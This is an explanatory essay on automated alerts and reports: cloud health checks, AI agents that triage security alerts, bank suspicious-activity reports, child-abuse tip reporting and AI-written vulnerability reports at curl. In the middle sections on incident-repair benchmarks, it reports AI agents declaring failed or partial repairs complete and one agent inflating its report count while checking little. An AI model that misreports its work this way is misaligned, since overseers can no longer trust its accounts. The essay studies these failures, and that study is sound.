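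By 5:30 a.m., health checks at AWS were flapping, and a program was reading the results. New servers had gone into service before their network settings arrived, so health checks on them alternately failed and succeeded. Software removed machines from service after each failure and put them back after each success. The extra work slowed the health checker, and the delays led other software to take more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring did not detect the problem until 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. A person watching the health checks would have seen many failures but little sign that the checks themselves were at fault.

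Customers could not open support cases to report what they were seeing until 2:40 a.m. AWS had designed the support site to bypass the account system if that system did not respond. The account system instead returned incorrect responses, so the site blocked legitimate users who would have been let through if the account system had failed completely.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across machines) can remove after failed health checks. The limit works even when the reports behind the decision are wrong, as a trading firm's pre-trade limit does. AWS planned to switch the automation back on because people can't keep hundreds of thousands of entries current by hand.

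### AI agents that sort security alerts

Security teams have the most extreme false-alarm problem because attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for a human analyst. At that rate, an analyst in the large operation would see an alert linked to a real attack about once every 833 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.

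Many of the other alerts aren't errors in the usual sense. A rule may correctly detect a suspicious pattern, such as a login at night, that turns out to be legitimate. Somebody has to check the surrounding activity to find out, and AI agents can now do this. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of organising such an agent. They replayed four days of recorded company data and gave each agent the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents could search the data before closing an alert or passing it to a human.

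The five approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Empty searches were a major reason. When an agent's searches found no records, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result is good evidence that there was no attack only if the search would have found one. Letting an agent review its own decision made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

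The researchers then built a system in which one agent commits to a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to humans, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the original five.

That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than real work in two ways. First, two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so anyone who knew this could have matched the new system by passing on every alert from those two rules. Second, attacks made up 18% of the alerts. The new system wrongly passed on about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If only 0.01% of alerts were real attacks, the same error rate would produce about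 120 false escalations for each true one, though analysts would still have about 99% fewer alerts to read.

### AI agents that report a repair

Other agents try to fix the fault as well. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set up working copies of business software, introduced faults and gave AI agents an hour to repair each one. They ran 3,000 trials on 20 tasks with models from five companies. After each attempt, hidden checks tested whether the service worked under continuing traffic, whether the repair survived a restart or a return of the fault's trigger, and whether the agent had changed anything off limits.

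The agents typically took their first correct step within 3.3 minutes, and a trial cost a few dollars. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. For comparison, Fu and colleagues cite a separate study of database faults in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases and the best automated system 17.9%.

An overseer who sees only the agent's final report will often read that a failed repair is finished. Agents declared themselves finished in about 2,675 trials, and only about four in ten of those repairs passed. Some of the failed repairs had restored the service but had broken a restriction or would not have survived a restart. The clearest failures came from tasks with several faults. In 595 trials the agent made only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of these it still declared the work complete. Fifteen of the 595 passed. For eight of the models, raising the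 reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%.

A model can diagnose a fault correctly without investigating it thoroughly. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on recorded faults and found that in about 30% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell these cases from properly investigated ones.

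*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods of repairing faults in a computer system. About 60 faults arrived within an hour, and many overlapped. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed set of rules without any AI came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The test was deliberately harsh, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and it used two inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. As faults accumulated, one agent went from filing about 4 reports per run to more than 35, while its checks of the system rose only from about 9 to 14. Repairs stayed rare, but someone who judged the agent's work by its reports would have thought it was getting much more done.

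Fu and colleagues also ran a small test that shows how an agent can check its work honestly and still file a false report. They changed one task so that an outside program restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported the fault as resolved. In each of those 11, it had tried writing to the database and succeeded in the moment before the fault came back. On the normal version of the task, all 17 reports were correct.

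The disk-cleaning script closes its ticket on the same kind of evidence. The hidden checks caught all 11 false reports because they tested the service again later and did not rely on the agent's account. A ticket system could also wait and test again before closing a ticket. But restarting a live service to test a repair can interrupt customers, so some teams may only be able to wait longer.

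## Machine-generated reports to financial regulators and police

A company that gets too many alerts from its own software can change the rules that produce them, but public authorities have less control over the reports that companies send them. Each company decides what to report, and the law often punishes a missed report but not an unnecessary one. Two American reporting channels now rely heavily on software. Banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and online platforms report suspected child abuse material to a clearinghouse that passes the reports to police.

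### From a bank alert to a database search

A *suspicious activity report* (SAR) is a form that a bank or other financial business files with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) to describe activity that may involve a crime. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), businesses filed 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day. Three years earlier, they filed 4.3 million.

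Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious. A program can do this alone because the rule requires no judgement. But criminals know the rule, and Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that they usually get around it by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. The SAR exists to catch such behaviour, and the definition of "suspicious" is deliberately vague so that nobody can plan around it.

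Suppose the owner of a small café deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,200 on Tuesday and $9,700 on Thursday. A bank's monitoring software might have a rule that raises an alert after three cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within a week. Other rules compare a customer's activity with their past activity or with that of similar customers. An analyst or another program then looks into the account and either closes the alert or opens a case.

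If the bank decides to report, someone has to fill in the form and write a narrative explaining who did what and why it looks suspicious. Takáts notes that FinCEN once estimated this takes 30 minutes to three hours. A language model can now draft the narrative from the case file in seconds, for a compliance officer to edit and approve.

The finished report goes into a database that 464 agencies can search with FinCEN's own tool. They ran 2.52 million searches that way in the 2025 fiscal year. Some federal agencies have also connected the database to their own systems. Searches through those systems added another 61.38 million, and software presumably ran most of them. A person may therefore first read a SAR only when a search matches it, months or years after the bank sent it.

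### How fines can make reports less useful

Takáts models one bank and the government. The bank can pay to check a transaction, and the result is either "high" or "low" suspicion. The bank then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether there is a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. The government chooses how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it proves money laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report. It does not fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

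Suppose 100 of 1,000 transactions are money laundering and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. The check flags 90 of the 100 criminal transactions and 90 of the 900 legitimate ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transactions, it files 180 reports and half of them are correct. Of the 820 transactions it doesn't report, 10, or 1.2%, are laundering.

In the model, the government does best by investigating each transaction in proportion to the probability of laundering. Suppose this gives it an 80% chance of uncovering the crime in a reported transaction and about a 2% chance in an unreported one. It then catches 72 of the 100 launderers.

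When the check gives a low result, the bank compares the cost of filing a report with the fine it risks by staying silent. It files if

probability of laundering × probability of discovery × fine > cost of filing

If filing a report costs $100, the bank reports all 1,000 transactions once the fine exceeds about $420,000. The government then learns nothing from a report, so every transaction has the same 10% chance of being laundering, and the government investigates each with a 16% chance of success. It catches 16 launderers, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

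A fine can also be too low. If a check costs $20, the fine has to be at least about $21,600 before the bank reliably pays for one.

| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $2,600 | Does not check or report | 0 | 16 |
| $21,600 to $420,000 | Reports only high results | 180 | 72 |
| Above $420,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 16 |

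(Between the first two rows, the model has no stable outcome in which each side keeps to one course of action.)

Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software cuts the cost of filing a report from $100 to $10, a fine of about $42,000 is enough to make the bank report everything. At $2 a report, any fine large enough to make the bank check also makes it report everything. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would probably reduce reporting costs, and suggested lower fines or a charge for each report.

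Automation can also help by making the checks cheaper. In this example, an effective fine exists as long as a check costs no more than 7.2 times as much as a report. The risk comes from software that writes reports much faster but doesn't investigate accounts any better.

### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts found that American data fitted the prediction. Fines rose steeply around the turn of the century. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, but money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", reports that banks send mainly to protect themselves. This evidence is suggestive at best, because prosecutions also depend on prosecutors' other work, and their priorities changed after September 2001.

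Better-controlled evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible, because in the model more pressure improves reporting up to a point, which the Italian banks may not have reached. Nobody has measured where that point lies for American banks, but penalties can be very large. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three businesses, including TD Bank.

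Some uninformative reports result from official rules rather than fear of fines. Marijuana is legal in many states but not under federal law, so banks file SARs on customers in the marijuana business even when they see nothing else wrong. About 80% of marijuana-related SARs record only that the customer is in that business, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

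In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published answers to banks' questions that should remove some of the reasons for defensive filing. A transaction near the $10,000 limit does not by itself require a SAR, and a bank doesn't have to document every decision not to file one. The figure of 4.8 million doesn't reflect these answers, which came after the 2025 fiscal year ended. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, but that figure doesn't measure whether the remaining reports are more useful.

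### What a later search can find

Nobody publishes the share of SARs that help an investigation, but FinCEN gives partial figures. In five FBI programmes, in areas such as complex financial crime and public corruption, the subjects of investigations appeared in 20,132 SARs, or about 0.4% of a year's filings. This is a low estimate of use because it leaves out hundreds of other agencies and any report that becomes relevant in a later year.

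At the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, about 10% of the criminal investigations opened in the 2025 fiscal year started from a suspicious activity report (SAR). In about 71%, the main subject appeared in at least one SAR. So SARs add to cases that began elsewhere much more often than they start new ones.

The best reply to the worry about unread reports is that investigators can search for a name without reading the millions of SARs about other people. A report that looked trivial in 2023 may connect two suspects in 2026. FinCEN also searches the reports for patterns. In August 2026 it published an analysis of 67,540 reports on suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025. Money transfer firms and similar businesses filed about 97% of them. Orrick (2026), a law firm, notes that banks and similar institutions filed only 3% but accounted for about $3 billion, or 61% of the money.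 Their reports covered roughly $1.5 million each on average, some 50 times as much as reports from the other businesses. The small transfers still mattered for the analysis because together they showed funds moving along known migration routes, which no single transfer could show.

The reply has limits, though, because appearing in a SAR is weaker evidence if banks report almost everyone. Suppose one in 100 people whose names investigators search is a launderer, and banks have reported 60% of launderers and 1% of other people. A match then raises the probability of laundering from 1% to 38%. If nervous banks report 80% of launderers and 20% of everyone else, a match raises it only to about 4%. The tax investigators' 71% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of people not under investigation would turn up in the same search.

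A match may still be useful because of what the report contains. Takáts assumes that the government learns only that a report exists, but an actual SAR gives accounts, dates and the names of other people involved. These details help an investigator even if the bank filed the report out of caution. A polished narrative written by a model from the same few facts adds less, unless the bank has also investigated the account.

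Investigators can also ask banks for information through FinCEN. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations and got 64,259 positive responses. Investigators can find accounts this way that no bank had considered suspicious, which partly makes up for missed reports.

### How platforms detect abuse material

The CyberTipline is the American channel for reports of suspected online sexual exploitation of children. A nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs it and forwards the reports to police in the United States and abroad. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for 2025, more than 99% of them from online platforms and the rest from the public.

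Platforms find most of this material with two kinds of software. The first recognises files that somebody has already identified as abuse material. It turns each file into a *hash*, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, and compares it with a list of hashes of the known files. Changing a single pixel changes an exact hash, but the privacy organisation EPIC explains that image hashes also match slightly altered copies, so two files can match without being identical.

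The second kind of software is a *classifier*, a program that has learned from examples to estimate how likely an image or message is to be abusive. Unlike a list, it can find new material, but it makes more mistakes and may flag a file that no person has seen.

Companies use such tools on a large scale. Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content from January to June 2026 and found more than 97% of them before any user complained. According to a July 2026 court ruling on FindLaw, Google sends some matches to a human reviewer and reports others without human review.

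NCMEC also shares a list of more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, and its analysts look at each file at least three times before adding it. These checks matter because a wrong entry could lead several companies to report the same innocent picture, and police might mistake those reports for independent confirmation when they all came from one list.

### When police need a warrant to open a file

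The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before a search, but it doesn't restrict private companies acting on their own. Police may therefore repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they go no further. In a 1984 Supreme Court case, employees of a freight company had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, so an agent could lawfully look at it without a warrant. In a 1980 case, people who received films by mistake had only read the labels, so agents needed a warrant to watch the films. American courts disagree about which of these cases a hash match resembles.

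In 2015, Google's software matched four email attachments with images that Google employees had previously viewed and classified. It automatically sent a report, with a code for the type of content, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments. A police officer opened them without a warrant, then used descriptions of them to get warrants for the suspect's email account and home. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that opening the attachments without a warrant was unlawful, because the officer learned more than Google's report contained and no Google employee had opened the suspect's files. The court threw out the conviction. It added that the government hadn't shown that the attachments were exact duplicates of the images employees had viewed earlier.

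In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Brillhart*. The court reasoned that a hash, unlike a label, comes from the file's complete data. An exact match makes it practically certain that the file is the one an employee has already judged illegal, and opening it would reveal nothing important. The Eleventh Circuit sided with two other federal appeals courts, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, against the Second, Fourth and Ninth.

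This disagreement is partly about what remains uncertain after a match. An exact match leaves almost no doubt that two files are the same, but the employee who classified the first one could have made a mistake. An officer who opens the file is checking that judgement, and the Ninth Circuit noted that the record did not include the employees' training materials. The argument from near-perfect accuracy also applies less well to image hashes, such as those used by Snapchat's tool, PhotoDNA, which are designed to match altered copies. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless held in January 2026 that police had stayed within the scope of Snapchat's search, as described in Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

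Classifiers are a harder case because there may have been no earlier viewing for police to repeat. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search must involve a human.

A ruling that police needed a warrant doesn't always free the defendant. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit found that a detective had acted unlawfully in opening files no Google employee had viewed. The court still allowed the evidence, as Lexipol's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet* explains, and upheld the conviction. In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit said that a hash match may well be enough to obtain a warrant, so the requirement need not end an investigation.

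Automatic reports that no human has reviewed can slow a police investigation. According to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, a warrant can take days or weeks, and automatic reports often lack the details needed to get one. Police can thus be left unable to open the file and without enough evidence for a warrant to do so.

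### Tips that police could not use

In April 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote that police had more reports than they could investigate and could not easily tell which ones pointed to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic details, and platforms often did not indicate whether an employee had viewed the file.

The number of reports has fallen since the period the researchers examined, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of this drop is weak evidence of a change in crime. The campaign group Fight the New Drug cites NCMEC's explanation that platforms changed how they report and could now bundle reports about the same viral content.

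Report quality still seems to have been a problem in 2025. More than 10% of the platforms' reports did not contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had taken place. At a dozen companies, including Zoom, Grindr and X.AI, more than half of the reports lacked this information. NCMEC still makes such reports available to federal police, but it can't send them to the force responsible for the area.

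The clearest case is Amazon AI Services, which submitted more than 1.1 million reports to NCMEC, about one in twenty of the total, after finding suspected abuse images in data for training AI systems. The reports included nothing about an offender or victim that police could act on. They also distorted NCMEC's count of reports linked to generative AI. Of those 1.5 million reports, only about 182,000 involved people possessing such material, making it or trying to make it.

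These gaps can be at least partly fixed. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI in early 2026. It also used company notices, internal alerts and manual review to identify more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, roughly one in 400, and escalated them to police. Without that step, officers would have had to find them among millions of duplicates and old images. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that platforms submitted were unique.

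### What liability and human review change

Banks and platforms both have a reason to report when in doubt, but the law requires only banks to look for things to report. A bank has to monitor its customers, and regulators can fine it if its monitoring is inadequate. A platform only has to report abuse material it actually knows about, and Ninth Circuit judges note that it faces a fine if it knowingly and wilfully fails to. Requiring platforms to search would raise a constitutional problem, because a company searching on the government's orders could count as the government's agent and need a warrant.

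A bank that fears a fine can therefore protect itself only by reporting more, while a platform can also scan less. Of the more than 2,000 companies registered to use the CyberTipline, only just over 300 sent a report in 2025. Many of the others may be small services with nothing to report, but the lack of reports is weak evidence of that if nobody is scanning.

Changes in the law can alter the number of reports even when behaviour online stays the same. After a 2024 law required platforms to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* states that reports concerning the European Union fell by about 58% after privacy rules first prohibited voluntary scanning in December 2020. An official who saw only that fall could easily have concluded that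 children were safer. A temporary exemption later allowed scanning again, but it expired on 3 April 2026.

Human review before a report is sent adds something different in each channel. A bank employee who knows that a café held a street festival can explain that week's cash deposits and close the alert. An employee who is still suspicious can add facts that the software didn't have. On a platform, a person who opens a file can catch a classifier's mistake or describe the content for a warrant application. Under the courts' current reasoning, that person's review can also allow police to open the file without a warrant.

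Reviewing every file by hand would be a poor use of people, particularly when the work means looking at abuse. Human review is most needed for files that only a classifier has flagged and least needed for exact copies of files that trained staff have already classified, where courts accept a hash match.

Reports should also state what kind of review took place. In the *Brillhart* case, the officer could tell from Google's report that a hash match had identified one of the files without a fresh human review. A similar note on a suspicious activity report could show whether an employee had examined the account or only approved a draft.

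## Software vulnerability reports written and sorted by AI

The people who maintain software, like those who receive banks' reports, now get more reports than they can process. Banks report too much partly because they fear fines, but nobody fines people for failing to report a flaw in somebody else's software. A language model can search a program for flaws and write up each one at very little cost, and the platforms that receive these reports have started using AI to sort them.

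### What a vulnerability report contains

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, such as reading private data or taking over a computer. Most flaws are ordinary bugs, which make a program misbehave but don't help an attacker. Anyone who finds a vulnerability normally reports it privately, so that the developers can release a fix before attackers learn about it. The reporter describes the flaw, claims a severity level and ideally includes a *reproducer*, a script or list of steps that triggers the flaw on another computer.

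During triage, the developers check whether the flaw exists, whether an attacker could use it and how much harm that would do. If they confirm a vulnerability, they write a fix and a public advisory, and the flaw gets a number in a worldwide catalogue called CVE. Security teams everywhere then have to update their software, so a needless entry wastes other people's time.

Many companies pay for valid reports through *bug bounties*, which platforms such as HackerOne run for them. Bounties made sense when searching code took skilled people a long time. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, shows how far the costs have shifted with an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each would cost $128,000.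 Each finding therefore cost about nine cents to produce and would cost $36 to review. Contrast Security has products to sell, but even if its estimate of the review cost is ten times too high, reviewing the findings would cost far more than producing them.

### Invented reports at curl in 2025

Curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. No company owns it, and only a handful of people read its security reports.

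Curl's bug bounty started in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. This raised the number of reports the maintainers had to read for each real vulnerability from about seven to more than twenty.

Many of the new reports came from language models. One example in Stenberg's slides names a function that does not exist in curl, describes a crash that does not happen, and includes output from a fabricated debugging session. Before language models, faking such a session took some knowledge of the code, and few people with that knowledge would have bothered. Once a model could do it in seconds, technical detail stopped being evidence that the reporter had found anything. Maintainers had to check the code each time before replying that the flaw wasn't real.

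Curl's bounty made reports worth sending even if they would probably be rejected. It had paid about $1,150 per vulnerability on average, so a report with a one-in-50 chance of success had an expected payout of about $23 for a few minutes' work with a model.

Curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake and announces a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

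### Accurate reports, but too many of them

The reports improved from March onwards. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invented reports were no longer a problem. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15% to 16%, and many more of the other reports described real bugs. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By late May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024.

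The table combines these figures, with the number of reports in 2024 set to 100. The 2025 column uses 5% as the share of reports confirmed, so the true number of vulnerabilities was probably a little lower than shown.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | about 225 | about 450 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 15% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 15 | 11 | 70 |
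| Reports per vulnerability | 6.7 | 20 | 6.5 |

Spring 2026 was worse for the maintainers than 2025, even though it looked like a return to normal by precision, because they had twice as many reports and each took longer. A maintainer can close an invented report on finding that the function doesn't exist. When the vulnerability is real, somebody has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, write the advisory and discuss it all with the reporter. In his slides, Stenberg puts this work at hours to days per report.

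Most of the reports now describe something that needs fixing, so better filtering doesn't solve this problem. If a team can finish seven reports a week and eight arrive, the backlog grows by one each week, even if every report is accurate. Reports also arrive in bursts. Stenberg's weekly email of May 18, 2026 mentions 18 reports in 24 hours, on a public holiday. Two years earlier, curl had received that many in two months.

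More capable models probably explain most of the improvement in report quality. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. The evidence that ending the bounty improved quality is weak, and removing the reward clearly did not reduce the number of reports.

### Closing for July and opening up in October

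*curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service. Because curl assigns its own CVE numbers, CVE rules require it to respond to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg decided to risk missing that deadline, since another body could assign a number in an emergency.

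*What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the result as "fine". The maintainers rested and caught up on work that security reports had pushed aside. Stenberg received one report at a private address and ignored it. Nobody needed an emergency CVE number.

The effect on users is harder to judge. If one report arrives a day and 15% are confirmed, a 33-day closure would delay reports of about five vulnerabilities, most of them probably minor. Stenberg did not know whether attackers had gained anything but thought it unlikely. The quiet in July is almost no evidence either way, because people with something to report had been told to wait. Stenberg also concluded from the lack of new support customers that commercial users were not worried, but they may not have heard about the closure.

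Reports kept coming in the autumn, and curl changed its procedure again. Since 26 October, the policy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) has required reporters to file flaws of LOW or MEDIUM severity on GitHub, where anyone can read them. Only HIGH and CRITICAL flaws, the top two of curl's four levels, stay private. Over the previous few years, the maintainers had quickly judged more than 90% of reports to be below HIGH.

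Outsiders can now help to assess a report or write the fix. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before, and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. A reporter might also underrate a severe flaw and post it publicly, though Stenberg says reporters almost never understate a problem. If he is right, their ratings are still somewhat useful, because a maintainer can treat "MEDIUM" as an upper limit on severity.

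### One email about 45 vulnerabilities

In late October, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service from the AI company Anthropic that scans free software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, an automated email arrived with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". It listed one vulnerability rated MEDIUM, 44 rated LOW, and another 23 findings classed as ordinary bugs. Each finding had its own write-up and a reproducer, and many had a suggested fix.

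Stenberg entered the 45 reports in the public tracker over several days to soften the impact on the team, and the maintainers then reached an initial verdict on each (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

| Curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified something wrong in the code, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The one rated MEDIUM turned out to be LOW, so the email had the right severity in four cases out of 45. The fix recommended in the last row would have replaced correct code with code that had the vulnerability the finding warned about, so a program that applied every suggested fix without review would have added a security flaw to curl.

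The scanner did well on the facts because they are in the code, and anyone can run a reproducer to confirm them. Severity depends on how people use the software, which curl's own code does not show. Stenberg writes that AI models often find a strange sequence of options that triggers unexpected behaviour but is unlikely to be used by any real application. In other cases the fault occurs every time, so a developer would notice it at once. A scanner might do better if it also looked at how published applications call curl.

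The label "vulnerability" may not have carried any information. That depends on how many of the 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs are vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers had not yet analysed those when Stenberg wrote on 18 November. The label was of some use if none of them is a vulnerability, but if two or three are, the rate is about the same in both groups and the maintainers could have ignored the label.

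Other careful searches of curl have had similar results. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the maintainers agreed with one. Stenberg wrote in an email on June 12, 2026 that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed curl for a week, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI. The review produced 22 issues, and the maintainers had confirmed one as a vulnerability by then.

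The email's 11% is hard to compare with the 15% to 16% of the spring because curl raised its standard for LOW in between. If three of the 36 bugs had counted as vulnerabilities under the old standard, the share would have been 18%. The people who set the standard also have to do the work that follows when a vulnerability is confirmed, which gives them a reason to reject reports. But the discussions are now public, and a dissatisfied reporter can appeal to the CVE programme. In the first such dispute over a curl report, which ended in June 2026, the programme upheld curl's decision.

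The curl project could not safely ignore this sender either. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanner to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed it within hours, rated it HIGH and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Nearly nine in ten of the scanner's claimed vulnerabilities are not vulnerabilities, but a filter that closed all its reports for that reason would have closed this one too.

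A report's length doesn't indicate its importance either. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. The best reporters add a short first paragraph of their own. By then, curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI in some way.

### Programs that sort the reports

HackerOne dates the start of the AI-driven rise in reports to February 2026, although the curl project complained about AI-written reports on the platform for much of 2025. *HackerOne launches h1 Validation to tackle AI flaws* (Knowles, 2026) reports that submissions reached a record in March, up 76% from a year earlier, and that about 25% of findings proved exploitable. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), HackerOne's own account of its response, reports that submissions in the third quarter of 2026 were 130% higher than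 a year earlier.

HackerOne now lets AI agents close reports that are clearly spam, duplicates, outside a programme's rules or merely informative. The agents process close to half of all reports, and Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions. The company introduced the closures gradually, after the agents had proved more accurate than its baseline. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

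Even if agents match human analysts, the chance that they wrongly close a valid report depends on how accurate those analysts are. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 250 are valid and agents close 500. If agents and humans are both right 98% of the time, the agents make ten mistakes when closing reports. If all ten involve valid reports, the agents have wrongly closed 4% of the valid reports. If both are right only 90% of the time, the agents make 50 mistakes and could wrongly close 20% of the valid reports. HackerOne does not give the figure, and no bounty platform appears to have published a rate of wrongly closed reports. A person could measure that rate by rereading a random sample of closed reports.

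If a reporter comments on an automatically closed report, the report goes back to a person, and companies can reopen any report. A reporter who has seen the flaw work will probably object. But a language model can also write an objection to every closure, so the comments may eventually need triage too.

The agents have to be particularly careful with duplicates. When several people run the same tools on the same code, they get the same findings, and closing all but one report saves a lot of work. Duplicates from the same model suggest that attackers could find the flaw just as easily, which is a reason to fix it sooner, but they aren't independent confirmation that the flaw is real.

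A competing platform, HackenProof, reportedly triages 70% of submissions with no human involved. It offers companies manual, AI or hybrid triage and recommends hybrid, in which analysts confirm every decision. Whether a person has looked at a closed report therefore depends on which service the company chose.

The software company Elastic received over 1,390 vulnerability reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI agent that does a first assessment for roughly $2. The agent agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports.

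That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because at curl a program that rejected every report would agree with the maintainers about 85% of the time. Elastic's system clearly does better than such a program, because it also reached 68% precision on a sample of 300 reports, with 84% of its recommendations correct. Those two figures still don't determine the miss rate, since both sets of invented results below match them but have different miss rates.

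| Out of 300 reports | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports the AI accepts | 90 | 30 |
| Invalid reports the AI accepts | 42 | 14 |
| Valid reports the AI rejects | 6 | 34 |
| Precision | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement with humans | 84% | 84% |
| Miss rate | 6% | 53% |

Elastic does not say where its system falls between such cases. It found that the AI was too sceptical about one common type of web flaw, so at least some of the errors were missed flaws.

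At Elastic, a person still makes the final decision on every report that the company's AI assesses. But that AI assesses only reports that HackerOne's AI has already passed on for validation. If HackerOne's AI stops a valid report, Elastic's engineers may never see it.

Elastic found that the biggest source of mistakes, for both people and AI, was accepting the reporter's view of the flaw. Early versions of the system adopted the reporter's language without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. Elastic now has a second AI reviewer score the severity before it reads the first reviewer's analysis. This prevents the second reviewer from copying the first, although both still start from the same report.

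Running the reproducer provides better evidence. Elastic's system does this on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes, and about half of the reported flaws it tests are real. In many of the other reports, the reporter had tested an old version or described intended behavior as a flaw.

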